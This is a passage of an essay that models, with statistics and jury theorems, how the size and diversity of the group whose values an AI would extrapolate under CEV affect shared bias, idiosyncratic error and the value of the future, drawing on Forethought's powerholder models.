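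The founder's personal quirks have become the team's group bias. To the team this would look like progress, because the typical spread of opinion falls by about 30 percent. Selection for similarity can be less harmful than this. If a team recruited the most typical members of its culture instead of people who resembled the founder, σ would fall and τ would stay the same. The expected error of ten people would then drop from 2.9 toward 2, but ρ would still rise, and almost all of the remaining error would be shared.

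### Choosing between a more accurate member and a different one

If a base has ten members from one group and room for one more, adding another member of that group would lower the expected squared error from 2.9 to 2.82. Adding someone from a different group would lower it to 2.65, about three times the improvement, even though the AI gives this person only one vote in eleven.

The outsider doesn't have to be as good a judge as the insiders. Suppose the outsider's personal offset has a typical size of 5.4, compared with 3 for everyone else. Consulted alone, the outsider would have an expected squared error of about 31, against 11 for an insider. As an eleventh member, though, the outsider would be just as useful as another insider, because averaging shrinks the effect of the larger personal offset and the outsider reduces the group's shared bias, which another insider can't do.

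Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, analyzed this trade-off more generally, letting members differ in bias, in variability and in how their errors relate to one another's. They set a modest standard, calling a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random, even if more skilled members may be more likely to be picked. They found that crowds meet this standard under a wide range of conditions. They also found that using a weighted average is almost always better than looking for the best individual, even if the members are biased, unless someone can identify the best member with certainty. This is a reason, besides the risk of choosing a psychopath, not to extrapolate the values of one supposed sage.

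A crowd that is wise in this sense can still be badly wrong. The designers' individual answers have an average squared error of 429. Their joint answer of 41 has a smaller squared error, 361 (19 times 19), but it is still 19 points too low.

Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that a crowd does best when its members' errors are as negatively correlated as possible. Such errors tend to fall on opposite sides of the truth, while independent errors cancel only by luck. They compare this with an investment portfolio, where an asset that does well when the others do badly can be worth holding even if its own returns are mediocre. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, which also allows for biased members, shows that diversity trades off linearly against individual accuracy in large groups.

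Size affects which quality to favor. Lamberson and Page's *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (2012) divides forecasters into types, where members of one type are equally accurate and have errors more closely related to each other's than to those of other types. In a small group, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In a large group, the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance with one another should dominate. (Covariance is a measure of how far errors move together, and for two members of one group in the model above it is τ².)

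Two invented types of people show why, leaving s aside. Scholars have τ² = 1 and σ² = 3, so one scholar has an expected squared error of 4. Travelers' personal views vary more, but they have less in common, with τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 8, so one traveler has an error of 8.25. Three scholars have a lower error than three travelers, at 2 against 2.9. With seven of each, the travelers do slightly better, and with a hundred of each they do much better, at 0.33 against 1.03. A mixture of the two types could do better than either alone. By this reasoning, someone choosing a base should care mostly about individual judgment if it has three members, and mostly about how much the members' errors differ if it has a hundred.

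This is hard to apply to values. Forecasters have track records, so an organizer can check how accurate they were and whether they missed in the same direction. Nobody has a comparable record of judging how much a pig's suffering matters, so an organizer can see how similar people's views are but can't tell how similar their errors are.

### When a wider base gives a worse answer

Everything so far favors drawing people from more groups, but τ² is an average over groups, and a particular group can do better or worse than that average. Suppose that humanity leans too high by 1, and that the members of one group lean lower than the rest of humanity by 0.8, so that they are too high by only 0.2. A large base from this group has a squared error of 0.04, while all of humanity has a squared error of 1. A base of ten members would also do slightly better than all of humanity, with an expected squared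 error of 0.94. Adding people from other groups would tend to move the answer away from the truth.

A large group is more accurate than humanity as a whole whenever its own offset is in the opposite direction to the humanity-wide bias s and less than twice its size. If group offsets follow a bell curve, about 48 percent of groups meet this condition when s = 1 and τ = 1. The proportion approaches half as the humanity-wide bias grows relative to the differences between groups. If s is zero, no group can be more accurate than humanity as a whole.

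A large group picked at random still has a higher expected squared error than humanity as a whole, 2 compared with 1. Choosing the right group can reduce the squared error by at most 1, but choosing the wrong one can increase it by much more. For example, if humanity's value is too high by 1 and the group leans another 1 too high, the group's squared error is 4.

The case for a narrow base depends on being able to tell which group is closer to the truth. Someone who knew the size and direction of humanity's bias could pick a group that leaned the other way, but could also include everyone and subtract the bias. Narrowing the base makes more sense when the chooser has only indirect evidence, for example that one group has much better information about how animals live. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (Eger, 2018) gives a stylized example with "non-experts", who are biased but vary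 little, and "experts", who are right on average but vary a lot. If only one of each is available, an observer may do better to follow the non-expert. If there are many of each, it is best to ignore the non-experts and average the experts.

This theory is the most favorable to Phlebas, who wanted to extrapolate the values of Nobel laureates. But it requires the laureates to be experts about values in Eger's sense and to have no common leaning, and it requires the chooser to know both things without any independent check.

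### Yes-or-no questions

An AI might instead put yes-or-no questions to its base and follow the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result about such votes in 1785. Suppose that voters decide independently and that each has the same chance p of being right. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. (The group should have an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

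The chance that a majority of n voters is right is the sum, over every number i of correct votes that makes a majority, of

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i voters are right. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) starts from this formula. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time with three voters, 75 percent with eleven, and 98 percent with 101. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, larger groups do worse, and the majority is right 25 percent of the time with eleven voters and 2 percent with 101.

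When each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority may therefore be almost certain to be wrong, and a shared bias can easily make voters that unreliable. If the designers voted on whether animal suffering deserves a weight above 50, the right answer would be yes, since the correct weight is 60, but only the designer at 52 would vote that way. Adding ten thousand voters from the same kind of town would make a wrong majority practically certain.

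A yes-or-no vote can also hide a bias. If the true weight is 60 and humanity's views are spread evenly around 55, most people will correctly answer that the weight is above 50, despite their five-point bias. If the question is whether the weight is above 57, the same bias produces a wrong majority. A small shared bias can therefore reverse the result, but only when the true value is close to the threshold.

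All of these results assume that there is a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that this doesn't require moral realism, because the standard can be one that people have constructed, as long as it doesn't depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how the votes are counted. What humanity would endorse after reflection can meet that condition when we compare different small groups. But if the standard is what *the group itself* would endorse, it changes whenever the group does, so a larger group has no fixed answer to get closer to.

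Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, add that the wording of a question matters. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union asks for a preference, while whether membership is "better for the UK" may have a correct answer. CEV extrapolates what people would *want*, so the theorem may not apply to it at all. It applies most naturally if people would want whatever they had concluded was right.

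Condorcet also assumed that voters are equally good. If they differ, a larger group can be less accurate, because its new members may be much worse than the existing ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the majority's accuracy can fall toward that of a coin toss. For yes-or-no questions, this is the case for a select base. The philosopher David Estlund's reply, as the encyclopedia presents it, is that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. If the organizers instead draw each group at random from one large pool whose members are all better than a coin toss, larger groups are again more reliable, even though the members differ in ability. This adds some support for the lottery that one of Phlebas's critics proposed.

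Limited study time can also favor a small group. Arrhenius and Markström compare one voter who gets all the study time with three voters who divide it equally. Accuracy starts at 50 percent and rises in proportion to study time. If all the time brings one person to 80 percent, a third of it brings each of three people to 60 percent, and their majority is right only 65 percent of the time. To do better than the single voter, the three would have to learn more than twice as fast, perhaps by teaching one another. The same reasoning supports Phlebas's point that programmers could study a few people more carefully than billions. But in the model, enough study makes anybody perfectly accurate, so it leaves out any bias that study cannot remove.

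### Votes with a common cause

Of Condorcet's assumptions, independence is the one a homogeneous group most obviously violates. A secret ballot keeps one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Voters who have never met may still have read the same report or grown up with the same concepts, and these common causes make their errors coincide.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines how shared evidence affects a jury's decision. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the same hair, and adding jurors would not add evidence. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences votes through the evidence, rather than directly as in Condorcet's. Given the evidence, jurors vote independently, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer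 would.

As such a jury grows, its majority becomes certain to match the ideal observer's interpretation. But the ideal observer is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the jury's chance of a correct verdict converges to the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If shared evidence misleads 20 percent of the time, even a very large jury will be right only 80 percent of the time.

Suppose also that each juror interprets the evidence correctly 70 percent of the time. A single juror is then right 62 percent of the time, counting the times when the evidence is misleading and the juror happens to misread it. A majority vote of 11 jurors is right 75 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right 80 percent of the time. Adding more jurors after that makes almost no difference. If 101 voters were each right 62 percent of the time and were fully independent, their majority would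 be right 99 percent of the time.

The model also limits what anyone can learn from agreement. Suppose guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial. In Condorcet's model, a unanimous vote to convict by a huge jury makes guilt practically certain. If the jurors share evidence that misleads 20 percent of the time, the probability of guilt stops at 80 percent, even if ten million jurors are unanimous. In a jury of that size, unanimity is no more convincing than a 70–30 split, which already makes it clear which way the evidence points.

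The town where the designers grew up corresponds to the hair. It gave all of them the same picture of what farm animals are like, and people from similar towns would only add another interpretation of that picture. Dietrich and List were writing about questions of fact, whereas an upbringing can also shape values without supplying any evidence. The mathematics changes little, because any common cause that sometimes misleads people puts the same kind of ceiling on the group's accuracy.

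An AI would presumably put many questions to its base, and a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann fits that situation. The common causes help people on some questions and mislead them on others, so a voter's chance of being right varies with the question. Suppose that a 60 percent chance is at least as common as a 40 percent chance, a 70 percent chance at least as common as a 30 percent chance, and so on. Then larger groups are more reliable across all the questions taken together, but their reliability levels off below 100 percent if the common causes ever mislead. On the questions where the culture misleads, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. A bigger homogeneous base would therefore be right more often overall but almost always wrong on some questions.

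A common cause can also be a person. In a model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides independently, with probability p of being right. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by deciding independently and judging correctly. The majority of a large group will overrule the leader's mistake only if each voter has a better than even chance of doing this, which requires the probability of copying to be below 1 − 1/(2p). If independent voters are right 60 percent of the time, the limit is one in six. Above that limit, the majority follows the leader even when the leader is wrong, and an enormous group is no more accurate than one person. Phlebas feared that the laureates might come under the influence of a single person or ideology, and by this calculation the influence would not have to be very strong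 to decide the majority's vote.

Not every correlation is this damaging. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that majorities still converge on the truth if the average correlation between voters is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström give his lower bound on the chance of a correct majority:

d² / (V + d²)

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and V is the variance of the number of correct votes. Correlation makes V larger. If every voter has the same accuracy p and every pair has the same correlation, the bound depends on group size only through the effective sample size, with this correlation in place of ρ. For p = 0.6 and a correlation of 0.1, the bound can never exceed 29 percent, however many people vote. Without correlation, the bound approaches 100 percent as the group grows. The true chance may be much higher than the bound, which uses only correlations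 between pairs and is often far too low.

Dietrich and List found a ceiling on a group's accuracy where Ladha found convergence to the truth, and Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows how the two results fit together. His main theorem covers both majority votes and averages of numerical estimates. A large group is very likely to come close to the truth if the average covariance between different voters' errors shrinks to zero as the group grows. In Dietrich and List's jury it doesn't, because all the jurors see the same evidence. A base from one group has the same problem, because the covariance between any two members' errors stays at τ² however large the base grows. If the base grows by adding groups, the fraction of pairs from the same group shrinks, and the average covariance falls toward zero.

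The theorem allows people to share errors with their friends and neighbors, provided that the average number of such connections grows more slowly than the population. Negative correlation is even better, and Pivato mentions parliamentary factions and opposing lawyers as possible sources of it. This is the statistical version of Yudkowsky's hope that hatreds on the two sides of a feud would cancel. Two groups with exactly opposite offsets have no group bias, compared with an expected τ²/2 for two unrelated groups. Pivato cautions that correlated errors *within* each faction might outweigh the benefit.

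But the theorem also requires each voter's expected vote to favor the correct answer. For numerical estimates, this means that people's errors must average out to zero, so there can be no humanity-wide bias. With s = 1, the average still settles on an answer that is too high by 1, however varied the base becomes.

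## What reflection does to each kind of error, in theory

Averages and votes combine people's current views, but an AI that extrapolates would first work out how those views would change with reflection. Reflection might correct the designers' indifference to farm animals, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. No experiment on real reflection comes close to what Yudkowsky has in mind, which could include giving a person new knowledge, a year to think, and fifty years of growing up. Simple models can at least show what would happen to quirks and shared leanings under different assumptions about how reflection works.

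### Reflection that shrinks or stretches errors

Suppose that reflection multiplies everyone's starting error by the same number, a, and that the method of extrapolation adds a procedural error, b:

error after reflection = a × starting error + b

The designers' joint answer of 41 is 19 points too low. If a is 0.5 and the procedure is perfect, their answer rises to 50.5. If the procedure also pushes every answer down by three points, their answer rises only to 47.5. We would hope for an a below 1, because people who learn more about pigs and notice contradictions in their own views should move toward the truth. But a could be above 1. The designers might start from a feeling that animals matter little, build a theory that justifies the feeling, and then use the theory to argue themselves out of their remaining concern. With an a of 1.5, their answer falls to 31.5 even if the procedure is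 perfect.

For m people from each of G groups, the expected squared error becomes

(as + b)² + a²τ²/G + a²σ²/(Gm)

When reflection scales group bias and idiosyncrasy by the same factor, the between-group share ρ doesn't change. The effective sample size doesn't change either, so ten similar people remain as redundant as they were before.

Reflection changes how much the choice of base matters. With the earlier values of s = 1, τ = 1 and σ = 3, replacing ten people from one group with all of humanity lowers the expected squared error by 1.9a². The reduction is 1.9 without reflection (a = 1), 0.02 if a is 0.1, and 4.3 if a is 1.5. A wide base therefore helps most when reflection increases people's errors.

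The procedural error b appears only in the first term, alongside humanity-wide bias, so changing G or m cannot reduce it. It might by chance cancel part of that bias, but nobody could count on this.

If a is below 1 and each round of reflection adds the same b, many rounds gradually remove the effect of where people started, and every error settles at b/(1 − a). With a = 0.5 and b = −3, the designers go from 19 points too low to 12.5, then 9.25, and eventually 6. Someone who started at 90 also ends at 54, so everyone on Earth would eventually agree on an answer that is six points too low.

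Convergence after long reflection is therefore good evidence that starting points no longer matter, but weaker evidence that people have found the truth. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, describes a similar possibility that it calls power convergence, in which many different civilizations end up with the same values because those values favor something such as economic power or a large population. Those values might have almost nothing to do with what is right.

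Reflection may also affect quirks and shared leanings differently, because people who argue with one another tend to notice what they disagree about. Suppose that the designers' discussions shrink quirks to 0.3 of their original size but group bias and humanity-wide bias only to 0.9. In the s, τ and σ example, the expected squared error of ten people from one group falls from 2.9 to 1.7, but ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and 95 percent of the remaining error is shared. Learning facts that nobody in the town knew could instead reduce the shared error while people kept their quirks.

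### Reflection as a random walk

Reflection might instead move people's values in directions that have little to do with where they started. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare reflection to a walk in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of their longer Forethought essay. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten meters are still close together whatever directions they take, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. Likewise, people may agree about values now only because none of them has reflected very much.

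In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse turn the comparison into a model. Each person's view starts at the same point on a plane and moves at random, independently of everyone else's. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. Moorhouse says the choice of two dimensions was arbitrary and that people would diverge faster in more dimensions.

The walk and the model imply that people move apart at very different speeds. Between ten meters and a hundred miles, the distance between people who keep to straight lines grows about 16,000-fold, in proportion to how far they walk. The distance between random walkers grows only about 127-fold. Nothing in either case pulls people toward a right answer.

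This kind of drift is nearly harmless to a large base if people drift independently. If reflection moves each of the ten designers by a typical 10 points, up or down at random, their average moves by a typical 3.2 points, and the average of ten thousand similar people moves by 0.1. The drift acts like extra idiosyncrasy. People disagree more, which may look alarming, but the average of a large group from the designers' town stays near 40, so reflection leaves its shared bias unchanged.

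The result is different if the members drift together. Suppose they all consult the same AI adviser, which accounts for half of the variance in each person's drift. The average of ten people typically moves by 7.4 points, and the average of ten thousand by 7.1, because adding people cancels only their independent drift. If all of humanity used this adviser, the shared drift would become humanity-wide bias. If the AI performing the extrapolation gave the advice, the drift would be procedural error.

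Forethought expects people to use AI advisers with different training and personalities, and gives this as a reason to expect their values to diverge. That divergence would protect a base whose views an AI averages, but the designers might not benefit from it. Forethought observes that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. Ten people with the same leaning might choose ten different advisers who share it.

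Members can also sway one another. This does little harm if they all have equal influence. If every designer moves halfway toward the group's average, the average doesn't change, although the narrower range of answers makes the group look more accurate than it is. Unequal influence does more harm. If ten members settle on a weighted average in which one persuasive member counts for half and the other nine share the rest equally, the ten cancel independent drift only as well as 3.6 people with equal influence would. If the group had ten thousand members and one of them still counted for half, it would do only as well as about four.

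### Yudkowsky's "spread" and growing up together

Yudkowsky uses *spread* for cases where a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable, intractable or random. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or you might have a 30 percent chance of wanting one, depending on things nobody can compute. Imagining a better version of a person can increase spread if the person hasn't decided what being better would involve, but it can also reduce spread. In Yudkowsky's example, you can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but if you were nicer you would predictably move to Australia.

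If there is too much spread, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. This is a sensible precaution against drift, but it does not detect bias. If every path of reflection takes a designer to 40, there is no spread, and the answer is still 20 points too low. Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI might be able to ignore many of the fine details of individual minds, because they might only add spread or not fit with what the rest of humanity wants. Those details are mostly idiosyncrasy, so leaving them out would make the answer easier to compute without bringing the shared part any closer to the truth.

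Under CEV, the AI extrapolates what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky doesn't want it to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People influence one another, and he hopes some of that influence makes them nicer. He says the AI might refuse to extrapolate other kinds of influence, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

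But growing up together also makes people's errors correlated. If a simulated Ann convinces a simulated Ben of a mistaken view, they share the error and no longer check each other independently. An idea that happened to catch on early could spread through the whole simulation. If a different idea had caught on first, the group might have reached a different consensus and found it just as obvious. The AI could check for this by comparing many runs of the extrapolation, but only if it treated the whole group's path as uncertain, as well as each person's.

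When the base is narrow, the result depends heavily on whom the AI models its members as growing up with. Ten designers who mature only with one another would keep hearing the assumptions of their town. The AI could instead model them as growing up among people from everywhere, who could try to persuade them, and still count only the designers' final wishes. This could remove part of the designers' group bias without widening the base, provided that the designers listened.

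### Reflection with several endpoints

Reflection may pull people toward one of several stable views. If so, people whose starting values differ only slightly can end up with different views, while people who start further apart can end up with the same one. Yudkowsky says that different starting definitions of extrapolation might similarly lead to different "self-consistent attractors", each best by its own criterion. He also writes of people who would or would not fall into a "niceness attractor" when extrapolated. A forum post, *The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms*, denies outright that all human values converge on a single attractor.

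Suppose that reflection moves anyone who starts below 49 on the farm-animal question to 30, and anyone who starts above 49 to 60, which is the right answer. People from the designers' town start at 40 on average, and their quirks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of nine points. Since 49 is one standard deviation above their average, 84 percent of them start below it and end at 30.

If the AI follows the majority, a base of three people from the town leads it to the wrong endpoint 93 percent of the time. The figure is 99 percent with nine people and more than 99.9 percent with 25. One person picked at random would have a 16 percent chance of reaching the right endpoint. Adding members nearly eliminates that chance, because the majority of a larger group is more likely to reflect the group's leaning.

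If the AI averages the endpoints instead, a large base from the town ends at about 35. That is worse than the 40 it started with, even though 16 percent of its members are now exactly right.

All of humanity might do much better. Its starting average is 55, so if people's views are spread evenly around that, most people start above the dividing line and reach 60. This removes the five points of humanity-wide bias from the majority's answer. But the result depends heavily on where the line is. If it were at 57, most people would end at 30, and the bias would grow from five points to 30 points.

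With several endpoints, reflection can make people more accurate in one sense and less accurate in another. It shrinks small differences between people on the same side of the line but widens them between people on opposite sides. For example, designers who start on opposite sides, at 48 and 50, end up 30 points apart.

Path dependence differs from a random walk, in which no one could predict where a person would end up. *Should we expect moral convergence?* distinguishes the two by whether knowing a civilization's early values would help anyone predict its later ones. If it would, the later values are path-dependent. If the process is too chaotic for that, they are effectively random, even if the early values strictly determined them. Choosing a base of people with better starting views helps if their endpoints depend on where they start, but if reflection scatters everyone at random, only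 adding more independent people helps.

### Acting only on what members agree on

CEV is supposed to act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, so we can treat it as a filter on errors.

Suppose an AI acts on a view only if at least eight of ten members hold it after reflection. If each member independently has a 10 percent chance of holding some odd view, the chance that eight or more hold it is about one in 2.7 million. If the members' common upbringing gives each of them a 90 percent chance of holding some other mistaken view, the chance that eight or more hold it is 93 percent. With a hundred members from the same background, the chance that this view meets the same 80 percent threshold rises to 99.9 percent.

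The filter would keep a truth that 90 percent of the members had noticed, just as it would keep an error that 90 percent shared. It would discard a truth that only one member had noticed, along with individual quirks. A larger homogeneous group makes these results more certain, because it is less likely to act on one person's odd idea and more likely to act on what the whole group believes.

CEV adds some caution by setting a lower bar for blocking an outcome than for bringing one about. In Yudkowsky's example, our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80 percent chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. This asymmetry protects against a majority's mistakes as long as somebody in the base objects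 to them. If the base is only the designers and none of them objects to how farms treat pigs, nobody uses the veto. In a base drawn from the whole world, a strongly opposed 5 percent might be enough to block that treatment. The asymmetry therefore protects better when the base is varied than when its members all share a blind spot.

### Whether one reflective person would be enough

If all reflection led to the same correct values, one designer would do as well as humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people believe something close to this, including some with antirealist views about ethics. These people think there would be quite a good chance of a near-best future even if a single person ruled the world. In the models' terms, they expect reflection to have one endpoint, with both a and b close to zero.

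The case for this view starts with two causes of moral disagreement that a superintelligent AI could correct. One is disagreement about facts, as when two people differ on legal euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The other is mistakes in reasoning that a person would admit as soon as someone pointed them out. The AI could also run billions of simulated reflections for each person, from many starting points, each lasting millions of years. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If so, centuries of disagreement among philosophers may be weak evidence of what better thinkers would conclude.

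A recent version of the view uses AI systems as evidence. *Dialogue* is a conversation about whether good is a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would all arrive at. One participant argues that leading language models came to grasp it somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that they are doing more than mirroring human values. The participant takes this as evidence that a mind superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality. But language models learn from human writing, so even a model with very good moral judgment could have biases that nearly all human writers share. It would be stronger evidence of convergence if minds with no human training data reached the same views.

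Forethought rejects the convergence view whether or not moral realism is true. If there is an independent moral truth, it is probably much stranger than what people currently want, so they may not be motivated to follow it. If there is no such truth, little would push people toward the same values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences that no human has ever had. Forethought compares relying on shared human preferences to produce this agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

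People may also decline to act on what they would conclude after reflection. In Forethought's example, you might suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer think your partner's interests deserved special weight, but still buy your partner a birthday present. Even if your wiser self explained the reasoning, you might not be able to follow it, just as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would struggle to follow an argument for online privacy.

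This is a serious problem for the hope that a single ruler would do well, because a ruler can ignore advice. It is less of a problem for CEV, in which the AI acts on extrapolated wishes and nobody has to be persuaded first. CEV doesn't avoid it entirely, since Yudkowsky would give less weight to wishes that a person's present self would find incomprehensible, at least when those wishes call for action.

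The haystack argument also depends on how precise the agreement has to be. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the future's potential value, and assumes this target is narrow. Reflective people might not agree that closely but still agree that pigs deserve much more weight than 41. Someone could therefore reject the convergence view as a whole and still think one person would be enough for some questions.

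Forethought also doubts a popular middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If human preferences are too vague to settle the details, humans would agree on them only if something in the world drew reasoners toward the same answers, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. Those arguments should persuade aliens too. *Should we expect moral convergence?* makes a related point about realism. Human values depend heavily on the fact that primates, rather than bees or tigers, developed higher intelligence, so humans would be lucky if reflection led them to the truth but not other species. If these arguments are right, either reflection leads nearly everyone to the same place, and one person is enough, or it leads hardly anyone to the same place, and a lone ruler's starting point could determine the outcome.

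### What a small random group does to outcomes

So far, a better base has meant one with a smaller expected error. It could also mean one that leads to a future containing more good, and group size can then matter in other ways. Forethought argues that if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view.

OscarD, a commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's post, thought this was probably right but incomplete. If the few are a random sample of humanity, they are more likely than a larger group to include nobody with the right values, but also more likely to include an unusually large share of people who have them. The expected share is the same for a group of any size, but the actual share varies more in a small group.

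The variability is harmful if returns diminish, meaning that giving people with the right values 10 percent of all power is less than ten times as good as giving them 1 percent. OscarD gave trade as a reason to expect this, since a small minority might be able to bargain for most of what it wants. MacAskill replied that he and Moorhouse had intended this argument.

Suppose that one person in a hundred has the right values. If the value of the future equals the share of power that such people hold, its expected value is 1 percent of the maximum for a group of any size. If the value is instead the square root of that share, 1 percent of the power achieves 10 percent of the possible value.

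| People with power, chosen at random | Expected value if returns are constant | Expected value if returns diminish |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Ten | 1% | 3% |
| A hundred | 1% | 8% |
| All of humanity | 1% | 10% |

Moorhouse replied that views on which good things have diminishing returns are often more sensitive to bad things, and that a larger group might contain more people who would cause them. OscarD added that power-seekers have worse values on average, so a group that seized power would not be a random sample. Concentrating power in such a group would lower the expected share as well as make it more variable.

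### When one person with the right values is enough

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, tries to estimate the best number of people to share power after AI has transformed the world. In its main model, a few of these "powerholders" are "bodhisattvas", who have the correct values and want to use as many resources as possible to promote them. A few are "rivals", who want the same resources for other goals. The rest are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in our own galaxy and don't care much about the distant ones. Since distant resources are cheap, bodhisattvas and rivals buy nearly all of them. The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share, which is the number of bodhisattvas divided by the total number of bodhisattvas and rivals.

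If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the chance that a random group includes at least one is about 0.1 percent for a group of 10, 1 percent for 100, and 63 percent for 10,000. If rivals are equally common, the bodhisattvas' expected share rises toward a half as the group grows and then levels off, because the group gains on average one rival for each new bodhisattva.

The plateau comes later if bodhisattvas, the people with the right values, are rarer. A bodhisattva needs a strong commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting and the right starting intuitions. Forethought guesses how common each trait is and multiplies the guesses, which gives anything from one person in four to one in a million. Averaged over this uncertainty, each tenfold increase in powerholders adds a similar amount of value until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million of them. The plateau comes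 earlier if rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas.

If one person has rare but correct values, an average or an agreement filter would mostly remove them along with everyone's idiosyncrasies. In the model's system of trade, that person can buy distant galaxies and put them to good use. Adding members helps a trading group because one of them might have unusual values that are right, whereas it helps an average because individual quirks cancel.

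Forethought considers two more benefits of having many powerholders. One is that they might jointly pay for something everyone values a little. If a dollar spent on this common good is worth a thousandth as much to each person as a dollar spent on a private project, no one would pay for it alone. But if at least a thousand people agree to contribute, each person's dollar brings in enough from the others to be worth giving. Forethought thinks people could value such goods anywhere from as much as their private projects to a millionth as much, so this benefit also levels off at around a million people. These deals move resources from people's idiosyncratic goals to their shared ones, and among people as similar as the designers, a shared goal may just be a shared bias.

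The other benefit is better reflection. A lone dictator may hear only from yes-men and sycophantic AIs. Forethought expects most of the gain from being challenged by equals to come from the first ten to a hundred powerholders. It says an ideologically uniform group could have the same problem as a dictator, and that adding a second group that disagreed with it would help. A larger group might also include someone with an unusual insight who could develop it and persuade the others. People without power could try this too, but they might lack access to superintelligent AI or be afraid to push too hard. Once at least one powerholder has AIs search thoroughly through all known value systems and invent new ones, more advocates for rare values would add little. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would run such a search, so there is little further benefit beyond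 about 10,000 people.

### Destroyers, and groups of similar people

Larger groups are also more likely to contain a "destroyer", someone who wants to ruin the future or is reckless enough to risk it. Forethought's examples of what a destroyer might do include starting a wasteful race to grab resources in space and triggering vacuum decay, a speculative event that would destroy the universe. In this version of the model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero.

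The table below assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and one in a million is a destroyer.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 18% |

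Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, and calculates that extra powerholders help until there are about 10,000. In this example, a million powerholders are worse than 10,000, because large groups have more to lose from destroyers than small groups, which would probably achieve almost nothing anyway. Forethought gives this case less weight than the others because it thinks one person is unlikely to be able to destroy so much.

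Combining its models, Forethought estimates that the best number of people is between 10,000 and a million, but warns that the answer is very sensitive to its guesses. It suspects the true number is higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The exact range deserves little trust because one of its main inputs ranges from one in four to one in a million. The conclusion that ten people are far too few is more robust, although it would fail if a large fraction of people would reach the right values on reflection, or if none would.

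All of these numbers depend on the assumption that powerholders differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen living humans do. Forethought calls this a major limitation and thinks it is especially serious for small groups, because a few people who seize power together, such as employees of a single AI lab, are likely to be close-knit and to come from similar backgrounds.

To see how much similarity might matter, suppose that people with the right values are still one in 10,000 worldwide but all come from a tenth of the world's cultures, where they are one in 1,000. If all 10,000 powerholders come from one culture picked at random, the chance that they include anyone with the right values is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if they come from all over the world. Adding a million more people from the same culture would leave the chance at about 10 percent.

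For a group of a hundred, the clustering hardly changes this chance, which is about 1 percent either way. A small group of similar people loses the disagreement that might have improved its reflection. Ten designers from one kind of town would almost certainly include nobody with such rare values, and they would have no one among them to question what their town took for granted.

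## Experiments and polls on when more people means less error

Researchers can't look up the right answers to questions about values, but they have asked crowds many questions with known answers and measured which errors shrink as the crowd grows. Some of these answers are outside facts, such as the length of a border, which a whole population can get wrong. Others are facts about the population itself, such as the percentage of adults who have had a vaccine, which a complete and honest count can't get wrong. Outside facts resemble an independent moral truth, while facts about a population are closer to the standard of humanity's own reflection.

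### Biases in opposite directions

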